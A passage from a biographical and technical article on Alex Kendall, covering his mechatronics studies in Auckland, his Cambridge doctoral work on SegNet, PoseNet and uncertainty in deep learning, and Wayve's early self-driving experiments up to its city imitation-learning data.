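# Alex Kendall: from computer vision research at Cambridge to chief executive of Wayve

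## Engineering studies in New Zealand and the move to Cambridge

Alex Kendall is a New Zealand engineer and the co-founder and chief executive of Wayve, a London company that develops artificial intelligence for self-driving cars. He studied mechatronics at the University of Auckland, then earned a doctorate at the University of Cambridge in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. Wayve grew out of that research. Its software learns to drive from data, whereas most of the industry relied on detailed maps and hand-written rules when Kendall started.

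The main dates of his career are these:

- 2006–2010: Kendall attends Christ's College, a school in Christchurch.
- 2011: He enters the University of Auckland.
- 2014: He moves to Cambridge on a Woolf Fisher Scholarship.
- 2017: He completes his thesis, wins a research fellowship at Trinity College and founds Wayve with Amar Shah, another Cambridge doctoral student. Kendall's *Brief Bio* lists prizes for the research in 2018 and 2019.
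- 2020: Kendall becomes chief executive. Shah held the post first, according to Platinum Media Group (2026), and a Washington Post item from March 2020, which NZEDGE summarises, still gives Kendall's title as chief technology officer.
- 2022: Wayve raises $200 million in January, a round that the University of Cambridge's *Alumni stories* describes.
- 2024: In May Wayve raises more than US$1 billion from SoftBank, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, as Engineering New Zealand reported.
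- 2026: By July the total has reached $2.8 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). In September Wayve (2026) announces supervised rides with Uber in London. The same month Mercedes-Benz agrees to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years. Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*, stresses that the deal covers driver assistance, in which the human driver stays responsible.

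### Drones, a farm and a degree in mechatronics

Kendall grew up in Christchurch. He told Trinity College, Cambridge, that he taught himself to solder circuits, write computer games and build drones. As a child he also designed a solar heating system for a roof with his father, an engineer, according to *Alex Kendall*, a University of Auckland alumni profile. In a later profile with the same title, published in the university's magazine *Ingenio* in 2024, he traces Wayve's origins to engineering projects on the family farm and to his first years at university. Founders often identify such origins in hindsight, but a published paper shows what Kendall was building at the time, and it is relevant to his later work.

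In 2011 Kendall went straight from school into the second year of the mechatronics degree, and he graduated first in his class with a Bachelor of Engineering (Honours). He told *Ingenio* that he chose mechatronics as the meeting point of "pretty much everything electrical, mechanical and software related". The degree also covers control engineering, so it teaches roughly the skills a person needs to build a robot alone. He spent most of his time in the mechatronics laboratory, 3D-printing robots and building drones, and sometimes slept under the desks.

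Kendall says the degree mostly gave him breadth. In the University of Auckland's *Alumni profile* (2018), a year into running a start-up, he said that he had since gone into a much narrower research field, but that the wider experience had been "invaluable" for leading a technical team. In *Ingenio*, he also said that a job as a resident adviser in a student hall and his time in the university's hockey teams had helped him develop early leadership skills.

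In a paper from May 2014, Kendall, Salvapantula and Stol, two undergraduates and a senior lecturer at Auckland, described a four-rotor drone they had built for US$350. It could hold its position relative to a bright orange ball using one camera and no GPS. All the computing happened on board. One processor handled flight control, and a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, analysed the camera images. The software looked for pixels whose hue, saturation and brightness fell within limits the students had tuned by hand, and grouped them into a blob. The blob's sideways offset in the picture gave the ball's bearing, and its vertical offset gave the relative height. Its area gave the distance, because a ball twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels.

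Three separate controllers then corrected bearing, height and distance. The camera supplied only about eight readings a second, too few and too late to keep the drone stable, so the team ran an inner control loop at 100 cycles a second using the drone's motion sensors. The distance readings were also very noisy, and the team smoothed them with a Kalman filter that accounted for the drone's tilt. This standard method combines a prediction with an uncertain measurement.

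In this experiment Kendall, then about 21, met on a small scale two issues that bear on his later work: special-case rules and the difficulty of tuning parts separately. When part of the ball left the picture, its visible area shrank, so the computed distance was too large and the drone would fly towards the ball. The students fixed this with a rule to keep using the last area reading if the ball touched the edge of the frame. Each controller settled in under ten seconds when tested alone. With all three running, the drone stayed stable in all five trials but took 240% longer to settle on average, because tilting forward to close the distance also reduces the lift that holds its height. The paper suggests tuning the three together or replacing them with one controller that handles all the axes at once. The test conditions were also easy, since the ball was stationary in the main tests and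 the team kept other orange objects out of the background.

Another drone did worse. In his final year Kendall entered the university's Velocity entrepreneurship competition with a machine for measuring pasture growth on farms. During the demonstration a rotor came off in mid-air and the drone spiralled down in front of the audience. (The competition must have had another name then, since the University of Auckland dates the programme's change from Spark to Velocity to 2016.)

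### The scholarship and Cipolla's laboratory

The Woolf Fisher Scholarship sends New Zealand graduates abroad for research degrees, nowadays at Cambridge. Sir Woolf Fisher, who co-founded the appliance maker Fisher & Paykel, set up the trust behind it in 1960. Universities New Zealand estimates that the award is worth $300,000 per student, covering study and living costs. Usually no more than three are awarded a year, and the selectors look for academic ability, leadership, "boldness of vision" and commitment to New Zealand, according to Universities New Zealand's *Bumper crop of scholarship winners headed for Cambridge* (2021). The Woolf Fisher Trust's *Woolf Fisher Scholarships 2004* lists Kendall as one of three scholars for 2014, at Trinity College.

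At Cambridge he joined the Machine Intelligence Laboratory in the Department of Engineering, where Roberto Cipolla supervised his doctorate. After a doctorate at Oxford and several years of research in Japan, Cipolla had become a lecturer at Cambridge in 1992 and a professor in 2000. The Royal Society's *Professor Roberto Cipolla FREng FRS* credits him with new methods for recovering three-dimensional shape from images, working out a camera's position from its images, and labelling the contents of a scene. The society elected him a fellow in 2022. He had long been interested in robots, and *Roberto Cipolla* (Cipolla, 2008) already listed the visual guidance of autonomous systems among his subjects.

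That made the laboratory a good fit for Kendall, who had just spent months getting a drone to find an orange ball. His student profile from the Centre for Science and Policy, *Alex Kendall*, lists his interest as deep learning for the perception and control of mobile robots.

### What a self-driving car has to work out

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on data so that they find useful patterns themselves. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this over many examples. For images, researchers mostly used convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of a picture, so the network can detect a pattern anywhere after learning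 it in one place.

The method was still fairly new to computer vision in 2014. In 2012, a convolutional network had won by a wide margin in the ImageNet contest, which involved sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and researchers were working out what else such networks could do. The students had set the drone's colour limits for "orange ball" themselves. A deep network would have learned its own criteria from labelled pictures, and could have done so even for things that can't be identified by colour limits, such as pedestrians.

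The two perception problems that matter most for Kendall's doctorate are semantic segmentation and localisation. Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel of an image with the kind of thing it shows, such as road, car or pedestrian. Training a network to do this requires images that people have already labelled. With funding from Toyota that began in 2007, Cipolla's group had built CamVid, a collection of urban driving video in which people assigned each pixel by hand to one of 12 classes. Localisation means working out where a camera or vehicle is and which way it faces. A self-driving car needs to know which lane it is in and how far away the next junction is, and satellite positioning alone is often too coarse for that.

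Most self-driving cars of the time used a modular system, with software built from separately engineered parts, and perception was the first stage. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2017 paper that Kendall co-wrote with McAllister, Gal and others, describes the usual sequence. Perception software finds the objects around the car and the car's own position. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go next. Decision software then plans a route and a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

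Such cars typically carried lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser light, and an HD map, a detailed survey of roads and lanes made in advance. McAllister and colleagues estimate that lidar has a range of about 100 metres. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers that distance in 3.3 seconds, which is about the furthest ahead that the prediction stage generally forecasts.

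The weakness of running software components in sequence is that an error in one affects those after it. The paper's example is the first death in a car with an assisted driving system. The perception software misidentified the white side of a trailer as bright sky, and the planning software acted on the error.

### One red light, two ways of driving

End-to-end learning trains one neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. For example, a car might be approaching a red light at 13 metres per second, or about 30 miles per hour.

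In a modular car, the localisation software finds the car's place on the HD map, which records the stop line and which signal belongs to which lane. The perception software finds that signal in the camera image and classifies it as red. A hand-written rule then requires the car to stop before the line if the signal for its lane is red, and the planner calculates when to start braking. With speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the car needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so at a gentle 3 metres per second squared it must begin braking about 28 metres before the line.

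In an end-to-end car, a neural network takes in camera images and outputs steering and speed commands. It learns to brake at red lights without being given a definition of a traffic light. The training data contain thousands of approaches to red lights, and training adjusts the network's weights until such images lead to braking. "We don't program rules that say 'red light, stop' or 'green light, go'," Kendall told *Ingenio*.

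The two main training methods are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Imitation learning adjusts a network until its outputs match what human drivers did in the same situations. Reinforcement learning lets the system try actions and adjusts it towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. McAllister and colleagues touch on a problem with each. For imitation learning, closeness to human driving is a poor final measure of success, because the aim is to drive much more safely than people do. In reinforcement learning, the reward has to balance several things at once, because a car rewarded only for avoiding collisions would do best by never moving.

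The red light example alone doesn't make clear which design is better. A temporary signal at roadworks is a problem for the modular car because the signal isn't on its map, so the car can handle it only if an engineer foresaw the case. The end-to-end car may cope if its training data included enough similar scenes. But it may also have learned the wrong pattern, such as braking when the car in front brakes, and then it might not stop at a red light on an empty road. If the modular car runs the light, engineers can check each part to find the one that failed, which they can't do with the few million weights of the end-to-end car.

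In the Cambridge alumni story, Kendall recalls that his doctoral work convinced him that HD maps, lidar and hand-written rules would be prohibitive obstacles to running self-driving cars at scale. By the time of that account, he was a chief executive who had just raised $200 million for the alternative. The 2017 paper is more guarded. It argues for joint training because a perception system trained alone may put as much effort into outlining the clouds as into spotting the vehicle immediately ahead. It also concedes that separate components are easier to test, and that learning to drive from the final commands alone takes large amounts of data. As a compromise, it suggests training parts such as segmentation separately first, then training the whole chain together, while keeping the intermediate outputs visible so that people can check them.

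## Doctoral research on computer vision and uncertainty, 2014–2017

Kendall's first Cambridge papers addressed both perception problems, labelling pixels and locating the camera, using one trained network for each. He then worked on how to measure how far a network's answer can be trusted. The Kalman filter on the drone had estimated the uncertainty of a single distance reading, but a network with millions of weights has no such estimate built in.

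### SegNet

Networks that classify whole photographs discard position as they go, since the right answer is "cat" wherever the cat is sitting. A car needs the position too, because it has to know where the road stops and the pavement starts. Badrinarayanan, Kendall and Cipolla (2015), in *SegNet*, kept the first half of such a network and added a second half that restores the position:

1. The encoder runs the image through 13 convolutional layers taken from VGG16, a well-known photograph classifier. Between groups of layers it pools the results, which means dividing the grid of values into 2 × 2 windows and keeping only the largest value in each. Every round of pooling halves the width and height, so five rounds turn a 360 × 480 image into a grid of about 11 × 15.
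2. At each round the network also stores where in its window the largest value was. If the top row of a window holds 1 and 7 and the bottom row 3 and 2, the 7 goes forward and the network stores "top right".
3. The decoder, also 13 layers deep, enlarges the grid again. It puts each value back in the stored corner and zeros in the other three, and trained filters then fill the gaps.
4. A final layer gives every pixel a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the label.

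The stored positions, or max-pooling indices, take two bits each, compared with 32 bits for a full-precision value. The team also dropped VGG16's last layers, which cut the encoder from 134 million weights to 14.7 million.

The first author was Vijay Badrinarayanan, who later took a senior post at Wayve. He had already written an earlier version with Ankur Handa and Cipolla, without Kendall. Badrinarayanan and colleagues credit a network by Ranzato and others as the inspiration for the indices, and the team behind a rival network, DeconvNet, arrived at the same idea independently.

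For road scenes they used the group's CamVid collection, which Gabriel Brostow, Julien Fauqueur and Cipolla had published in 2009. It had 367 training and 233 test images, with 11 classes. The usual score, mean intersection over union (IoU), is the area where the predicted and true labels for a class overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. SegNet reached 60.1%, against 59.8% for DeconvNet, a much larger network, and 52.0% for the widely used Fully Convolutional Network (FCN). All three had trained on 3,433 road images from several collections. The group's next paper lists SegNet at only 50.2% on the same test, apparently without the extra images.

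SegNet's accuracy varied by class in ways that matter to a driver. It labelled 96% of road pixels correctly but only 62% of pedestrian pixels and 37% of cyclist pixels. On SUN RGB-D, a set of indoor photographs with 5,050 test images and 37 classes, its mean IoU was 31.8%. The memory saving also reduced accuracy. In trials of smaller networks on CamVid, one that kept the encoder's values in full scored 50.1%, while the version with indices scored 47.7%.

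The University of Cambridge counts the paper among the most cited in its journal and its field. It appealed to people partly because the team released the code and put a working demonstration online.

### PoseNet

*PoseNet*, the first of the 2015 papers, presents a network that estimates a camera's position and direction from a single colour image. Kendall, Grimes and Cipolla (2015) built it by replacing the final classification layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with layers that output seven numbers, three for position and four for rotation.

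Training minimises the position error plus β times the rotation error. The factor β is necessary because the two errors come in different units, and the team had to search for a good value for each scene. The values ranged from 120 to 750 indoors and from 250 to 2,000 outdoors. Training separate networks for position and rotation worked worse, because information about one helps a network learn the other.

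A pedestrian filmed five places in Cambridge with a smartphone, and existing software calculated the camera positions by matching points between frames, so nobody had to label the training images by hand. The team released the labelled images as the Cambridge Landmarks dataset and used an existing dataset, 7 Scenes, for indoor tests. The network took 5 milliseconds per image. Its typical error was about 2 metres and 6 degrees outdoors, and half a metre and 10 degrees indoors.

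Those errors are large for driving, because a system with a two-metre error can identify a car's street but may get its lane wrong. Indoors, a rival method that also used depth measurements was generally far more accurate, with a median error of 3 centimetres in one scene against PoseNet's 32. PoseNet's advantage was that it still gave plausible positions in fog, at night and with heavy motion blur, where matching individual points failed. Kendall and colleagues could judge those positions only by eye, because the software that supplied the true positions also failed in those conditions.

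Another comparison casts some doubt on what the network had learned. The team tested PoseNet against a lookup that returned the position of the most similar training image, as measured by PoseNet's own internal features. PoseNet was more accurate in most scenes, but in the largest, a 500-metre stretch of street, its median position error was 3.67 metres, compared with 1.95 metres for the lookup. Kendall later called his approach naive because it ignored decades of theory about camera geometry. In 2017 he and Cipolla published a version that used some of that theory in training.

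### Bayesian SegNet

The probabilities from SegNet's final layer only rank the classes against one another, and do not measure the network's confidence. A network trained without images of horses must still divide 100% among its classes when given a picture of one, and may assign most of it to "car".

In *Bayesian SegNet*, Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015) got a second measure from dropout, a standard training technique. It switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, also at Cambridge, had shown that leaving it on approximates a Bayesian calculation in which many plausible sets of weights each produce a prediction.

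The method therefore runs the same image through the network many times, typically 50, with different units switched off each time. The average of the runs gives the label, and the variance between them gives the uncertainty. For example, two pixels might both average 60% for "pedestrian". If every run gives the first pixel 60%, its variance is zero. If the runs for the second range from 20% to 100%, its result depends heavily on which units were on, and a planner should treat it with more caution.

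The network was more accurate where the variance was lower. It labelled 86.7% of all CamVid test pixels correctly, 98.5% of the more certain half, and 99.7% of the most certain tenth. Uncertainty was high along the borders of objects, on distant or partly hidden objects, and on objects that look alike, such as cyclists and pedestrians.

Kendall and colleagues put the accuracy gain at 2–3% across three networks. On Pascal VOC, a test of everyday objects, mean IoU rose by 1.4 points for SegNet, 1.8 for Dilation Network and 3.2 for FCN. On CamVid, the score rose from 50.2% to 63.1%, but most of that larger gain probably came from training with dropout, not from the repeated runs. The team separated the two effects in the smaller version of SegNet, where dropout in training raised the score from 46.4% to 55.7% and fifty runs per image then added 0.1 points. The repeated runs were mainly useful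 for producing the map of uncertainty, but ten runs took 90 milliseconds per image, compared with 35 for an ordinary SegNet pass.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Bayesian SegNet's uncertainty had different causes. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) set out to measure two kinds of uncertainty separately. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as an unclear border between road and pavement, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty concerns the model itself, and more training data can reduce it, as more pictures of cyclists would for a network that is unsure about cyclists.

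They measured epistemic uncertainty with dropout, as before. For aleatoric uncertainty they gave the network a second output, σ, the size of error to expect at each pixel. Nobody can label the "correct" σ, so the network has to learn it from the training loss. If errors follow a bell curve of width σ, the loss for one example with error *e* is

*e*²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

If a car is 20 metres away and the network places it at 22, the error is 2. The loss is 2.00 with σ = 1, falls to 1.19 with σ = 2, and rises to 1.51 with σ = 4. The first term penalises a σ that is too small for the error, and the second penalises one that is too large, so the loss is lowest when σ equals the actual error. The error on a new image is unknown, so the network learns to predict the typical error for images with similar features, such as reflective surfaces or distant objects.

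The formula also makes training more robust. It divides an example's squared error by 32 when σ = 4 and by 2 when σ = 1, so noisy examples and wrong labels affect the weights less. In their experiments, Kendall and Gal used a variant based on absolute error, because it usually works better than squared error in vision.

They combine the two kinds by adding the variance between dropout runs to the average σ². If three runs give distances of 18, 20 and 22 metres for a car, the variance between them is 2.67. With σ = 1 in each run, the total variance is 3.67, a standard deviation of about 1.9 metres.

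Modelling uncertainty had a small effect on accuracy. On CamVid, a newer network scored 67.1% without it, 67.4% with aleatoric uncertainty, 67.2% with epistemic uncertainty and 67.5% with both. In depth estimation on Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes, modelling both reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, but a measure that gives more weight to large errors got slightly worse.

To see how the two quantities changed with the training data, Kendall and Gal trained networks on a quarter, half or all of a dataset, then tested them on familiar scenes and on indoor photographs from another dataset, NYUv2.

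| Task | Training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | ¼ of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth | ½ of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Labelling | ¼ of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Labelling | ½ of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| Labelling | All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
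| Labelling | All of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

(The units differ between the two tasks, so only rows for the same task are comparable.)

As the theory predicts, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose on unfamiliar scenes, almost ninefold in the labelling task. Aleatoric uncertainty did not fall steadily with more data. Kendall and Gal also conclude that it does not rise on unfamiliar images, which holds for depth. For labelling it more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264, so the two kinds of uncertainty were less cleanly separated than they claim. They noticed a related overlap themselves. When a network had only one of the two measures, that measure ranked pixels in much the same order as the other would have.

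The kind of uncertainty that flags unfamiliar scenes for a car takes more computation than the kind given by the σ output, which adds almost nothing to the running time. Fifty dropout runs can slow a network fiftyfold. Kendall and Gal's network already took 150 milliseconds per image on a powerful graphics card, so fifty runs could take 7.5 seconds, in which a car at 13 metres per second travels nearly 100 metres. They left a real-time method to future research. They also suggest that tools for estimating uncertainty could have averted the fatal trailer crash, but they did not test this, and the dropout runs can agree on a wrong answer.

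### Passing doubt down the line

The central argument of *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is that an uncertainty map has little value if the next piece of software does not use it. Its seven authors included Kendall, Gal, Cipolla and Amar Shah.

McAllister and colleagues imagine a self-driving car approaching a junction while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception software detects the other car but misses its flashing indicator, giving "no indicator" a probability of, say, 60%. If it passes on only the most likely answer, the prediction software treats "no indicator" as certain and forecasts that the other car will go straight on, so the planner drives into that car's path. If it passes on both probabilities, the prediction software can work out a substantial chance of a turn and the planner can slow down, even though the perception software has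 made the same mistake.

For this to work, every component had to accept probabilities as well as produce them. Robotics researchers had long built components with uncertain outputs, but McAllister and colleagues knew of no work on predicting road users' movements that took uncertain perception as input. One option was to pass on a set of samples, such as 50 possible versions of the scene, though this was hard to do in real time. They also wanted the planner to respond to uncertainty, for example by moving the car to get a better view.

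The junction example is a thought experiment, not supported by measurements. The proposal also assumes that the probabilities are about right. If the perception software gave the indicator a 1% chance when the true figure was 40%, passing that number on would do little good. In his slides for the paper by McAllister and colleagues, Kendall lists this among the open problems, noting that models "often underestimate uncertainty". Above a diagram of the modular pipeline he wrote "This doesn't scale", before turning to end-to-end learning. He was therefore arguing for better communication between modules at about the time he was losing confidence in the modular approach. The two positions are compatible, since McAllister and colleagues wanted to train the whole chain jointly, but Wayve later concentrated on end-to-end learning.

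### Where dropout falls short

One problem with dropout is that the engineer chooses how many units to switch off, and a higher rate tends to produce more disagreement whatever the image. Bayesian SegNet used a rate of 50%, and Kendall and Gal used 20%. The runs are also variations on a single trained network, so they can share its errors. In his doctoral thesis, *Geometry and Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Kendall (2017) accepts that the approach often underestimates uncertainty. He adds that the bell curve may be the wrong shape, especially for forecasts. For example, a car at a junction may go left or right, and the average of the two is a path it will not take.

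One alternative is a deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starting weights and compares their answers. McAllister and colleagues were wary of ensembles in 2017 because the resulting uncertainties do not necessarily combine meaningfully along a pipeline. Ensembles still became a standard reference point, and both *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (2021) and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) cite the method. An ensemble needs fewer passes than dropout but requires training and storing every network.

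Gal later worked on the speed problem he and Kendall had left open, developing methods that need only one pass. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), which he co-wrote, measures how far a network's internal description of a new image lies from those of its training images. Researchers are still developing ways to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026), which cites the 2017 paper, proposes a new method.

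The segmentation and localisation networks became outdated sooner. By 2017, the plain network in Kendall and Gal's tests beat Bayesian SegNet on CamVid by four points. Transformer networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly, have since taken over much of the field. In his thesis, Kendall acknowledges that SegNet often misses objects at different scales and that PoseNet cannot match the precision of classical geometric methods.

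### The thesis and its prizes

Kendall submitted the thesis in November 2017. It combines these papers with work on video and on estimating depth from paired cameras. Two ideas recur throughout the thesis. The first is that a network need not learn everything from scratch, because people already understand the geometry of the physical world. The second is that data can't explain everything, so a system needs a measure of its model's uncertainty.

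Both ideas appear in the chapter on video, where a network labels pixels, estimates depth and tracks motion at once. Kendall found that giving a network memory of earlier frames made its labels slightly worse, because objects move and the remembered features no longer line up with them. Shifting the features to follow the estimated motion fixed this. Together with a penalty for inconsistent labels, it raised mean IoU from 63.9% to 65.9% and the share of pixels with consistent labels from frame to frame from 82% to 94%. To balance errors in metres, pixels and probabilities, he reused the σ formula with one learned σ for each task, an approach he had developed with Gal and Cipolla. PoseNet's β, which served the same purpose, had needed a manual search.

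The thesis won the 2018 BMVA Prize for the best British doctoral thesis in computer vision. In 2019, ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, set up a PhD award, and the first round covered three years of theses. Kendall was one of the winners, as was Diederik Kingma, who co-invented one of the most widely used training methods in deep learning.

By the time Kendall submitted his thesis, the video network was running at 25 frames a second in a prototype self-driving car on public roads in Cambridge. It produced a description of the road but did not steer the car. Kendall ends the thesis by asking what such representations are for, and lists "Learning to Act" as the last item of future work.

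## Founding Wayve and learning to drive from data, 2017–2020

Kendall had already founded Wayve to pursue "Learning to Act" when he listed it as future work in November 2017. Several months at a drone start-up in California had helped persuade him to start the company.

### Skydio, Scape and the decision to go further than perception

The start-up was Skydio, which was developing a self-flying drone that follows its owner. Kendall worked there from July 2016 to March 2017, according to a Lessie AI profile that appears to copy his LinkedIn entries. At first the drone could only follow people in a blue T-shirt, much as his Auckland drone could only follow an orange ball. As an intern, Kendall built the company's first deep learning system, which let the drone follow people whatever they wore. In episode 6 of *Tech Unheard*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm, he said he had also learned at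 Skydio what venture capital could pay for. By then he needed a team and felt he had almost reached the limits of what he could do at a university.

Kendall told Trinity College, Cambridge that spending time with Skydio and another start-up, Scape, got him excited about venture-backed growth. Scape's software worked out a device's position in a city from camera images, the problem he had tackled with PoseNet. But according to the Lessie AI profile, he became Scape's scientific adviser in October 2017, after he had founded Wayve, and held the role until January 2020. He may have known the company informally before he became an adviser. Facebook bought Scape in 2020.

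Deep learning had already displaced older methods in perception, and Kendall expected it to spread through the rest of a robot's software, including the controls. He told Arm that a couple of big companies had offered to buy the technology he was working on, in some cases to use it for perception or labelling data. He was sceptical, because "the point of a computer vision system is to make decisions". He also recalls that many people laughed at the idea of end-to-end learning for robots. Success may have coloured his memory, but his account is consistent with the fact that most commercial teams at the time were building modular systems.

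### A fellowship, a thesis and a company

In 2017 Trinity College, Cambridge elected Kendall to a junior research fellowship. The college awards these by open competition, normally decided at the start of the year, and they usually last four years. Trinity later stated that it elected him after his doctorate, but its *Annual Record 2016–2017* (2017) lists him that October as "Mr Alex Kendall", among new fellows who were mostly "Dr". That fits the Lessie AI profile, according to which he won the fellowship in the third year of his PhD and held it from January 2017 to October 2021. January is probably the date of the decision, since a four-year term ending in October 2021 would have begun in October 2017.

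Kendall and Amar Shah incorporated Wayve on 21 August 2017. The University of Auckland says Kendall founded it after completing his doctorate, but his thesis is dated November 2017, and he told Arm that he was writing it while raising the first round of funding. He therefore founded the company before finishing the doctorate. The University of Cambridge also says, in *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*, that both founders set it up during their PhDs.

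Kendall then held the fellowship alongside his work at the company for about four years. His own list of talks includes one to Trinity's fellows in May 2018 on teaching robots to see. He told the University of Cambridge that few universities would have let him start a business, raise venture capital and keep a research post.

Shah came from Zoubin Ghahramani's machine learning group. Kendall had used Ghahramani and Gal's work on dropout in his own research. Shah was the first chief executive and Kendall was the chief technology officer, his title in an early CogX speaker biography. The Lessie AI profile lists Kendall as chief executive from September 2017, which omits Shah's time in the post. They built a prototype in a Cambridge garage and tried to recruit lab mates who, Kendall says, had seven-figure offers from large technology companies.

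### One network or many parts

Researchers had been training single neural networks to drive since at least 1989, when the ALVINN system used a small one to predict steering from camera images and laser measurements. In 2016 engineers at Nvidia trained a deeper network to steer along roads, but a human had to take over for lane changes and turns. Codevilla, Mueller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, identified one reason for this limitation. At a junction, the correct action may be to turn left, turn right or do neither, depending on the route, so a network cannot choose it from the image alone. The researchers gave the network a route command as well, and tested this in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale truck.

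The following year, Wayve's founders made their case against modular systems in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018). They argued that engineers must specify and tune each component separately, although the components depend on one another in complex ways, which makes the system hard to extend to more difficult driving. Kendall had met a smaller version of this problem when his drone's three controllers interfered with one another. Modular systems also need maps, whereas people can drive on unfamiliar roads with simple directions. End-to-end training reduces the separate tuning by adjusting every weight towards one goal.

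*Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (Hawke, Shen and colleagues, 2019), a later Wayve paper, acknowledges that modular systems performed well on motorways and in modern suburbs. The most serious objection to end-to-end learning concerned safety testing. Engineers can check a traffic-light detector against thousands of labelled photographs before the car moves, and the 2017 safety paper that Kendall and Shah co-wrote had conceded that separate components are easier to test. With a single network, engineers have fewer intermediate results to check and depend more on test drives, which reveal little about rare dangers.

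Wayve's first experiments addressed the more basic question of whether a network could learn to drive a real car, and did not answer that objection.

### Learning to Drive in a Day

The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg, with a single camera at the front of its roof. Kendall and colleagues fitted motors to work the brake and steering, and a computer on board did all the calculations. The task was to stay in lane along 250 metres of private road. Each training run, or episode, went as follows:

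1. The network takes in the camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle. It outputs a steering angle and a target speed, and an ordinary controller works the throttle to reach that speed.
2. The software adds random noise to the commands so that the car tries different actions. More noise means more variety, but it also makes the car less predictable for the safety operator, a trained person who can take control.
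3. The car earns a reward equal to its forward speed at each step. Speed added up over time is distance, so the car earns more the further it gets.
4. The episode ends when the operator intervenes because the car has left its lane and cannot recover, or when the car exceeds 10 km/h.
5. The operator drives back to the centre of the lane, which takes about 10 seconds. Meanwhile the computer makes 250 training updates in about 25 seconds.

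The algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a standard form of reinforcement learning that trains two networks together. One, the actor, chooses the steering and speed. The other, the critic, estimates *Q*, the total future reward the car can expect after that choice. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate towards

*r* + 0.9 × *Q*(next)

where *r* is the reward just earned and *Q*(next) is the critic's estimate for the following step. Suppose the critic's estimate was 20, the car earns 2, and the next estimate is 15. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 15 = 15.5, so the critic had been too optimistic and training lowers its estimate. If the operator intervenes at that step, there is no future reward to add and the target is just 2. The actor's weights then shift towards actions that the critic rates more highly. In this way, an intervention gradually lowers the value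 of the steering that led to it, without anyone telling the network where the lane is.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counted about 35% as much as an immediate one, so the car was learning to avoid trouble in the next few moments more than to plan for the road further ahead.

The team compared giving the network raw pixels with giving it images compressed by a variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to reduce an image to a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the picture.

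| Driving method | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per intervention in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | – | – | – | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 22.7 |
| Learned from raw pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | No interventions |

The car learned to drive the whole road after covering less than its length in training. However, the team trained and tested it on the same road, and Kendall and colleagues report only the best result for each version, so readers cannot tell how often training failed. The 15 minutes also exclude the time the team spent building a simulator of country roads and using it to choose settings such as the amount of noise. The car did not have to deal with traffic, since the operator could cancel an episode if another driver wanted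 to use the road.

Kendall and colleagues acknowledged limits of the reward. It included no destination, and a car could score well by avoiding difficult turns. It would also become less informative as the car improved, because the car would get fewer corrections to learn from.

Kendall and colleagues describe the work as the first application of deep reinforcement learning to autonomous driving. The word "deep" matters because Riedmiller and others had reported in 2007 that a real car learned to drive in 20 minutes using reinforcement learning. That car followed a GPS track in an area without obstacles, and its reward depended on how closely it kept to the track. Kendall and colleagues used camera images and a much sparser reward. In a later blog post, quoted by the University of Cambridge, Kendall wrote that Wayve was the first in the world to show such a system learning to drive a real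 vehicle "from computer vision", a qualification that distinguishes it from the 2007 car.

The result came after weeks of failed attempts. Kendall told Arm that he took the car to the test site by himself one weekend and kept going until it worked. He remembers the team's delight when he showed them, and also how limited the system was.

### Thirty hours of city driving

Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, which makes it hard to use in a city, where mistakes can endanger other people. One alternative was to learn in a simulator. In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on simulated driving commands while it also learned to translate between simulated and real images. The network could then follow a lane on real roads, without any real images labelled with the correct steering.

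For city streets, Wayve turned to imitation learning. Hawke and colleagues, including Kendall and Shah, recorded about 30 hours of human driving over six months in an unnamed European city. The training set contained 27.2 hours and 613 km of driving by eight drivers. Most of it was nearly straight driving, so the team gave more weight to the rarer turns and changes of speed.

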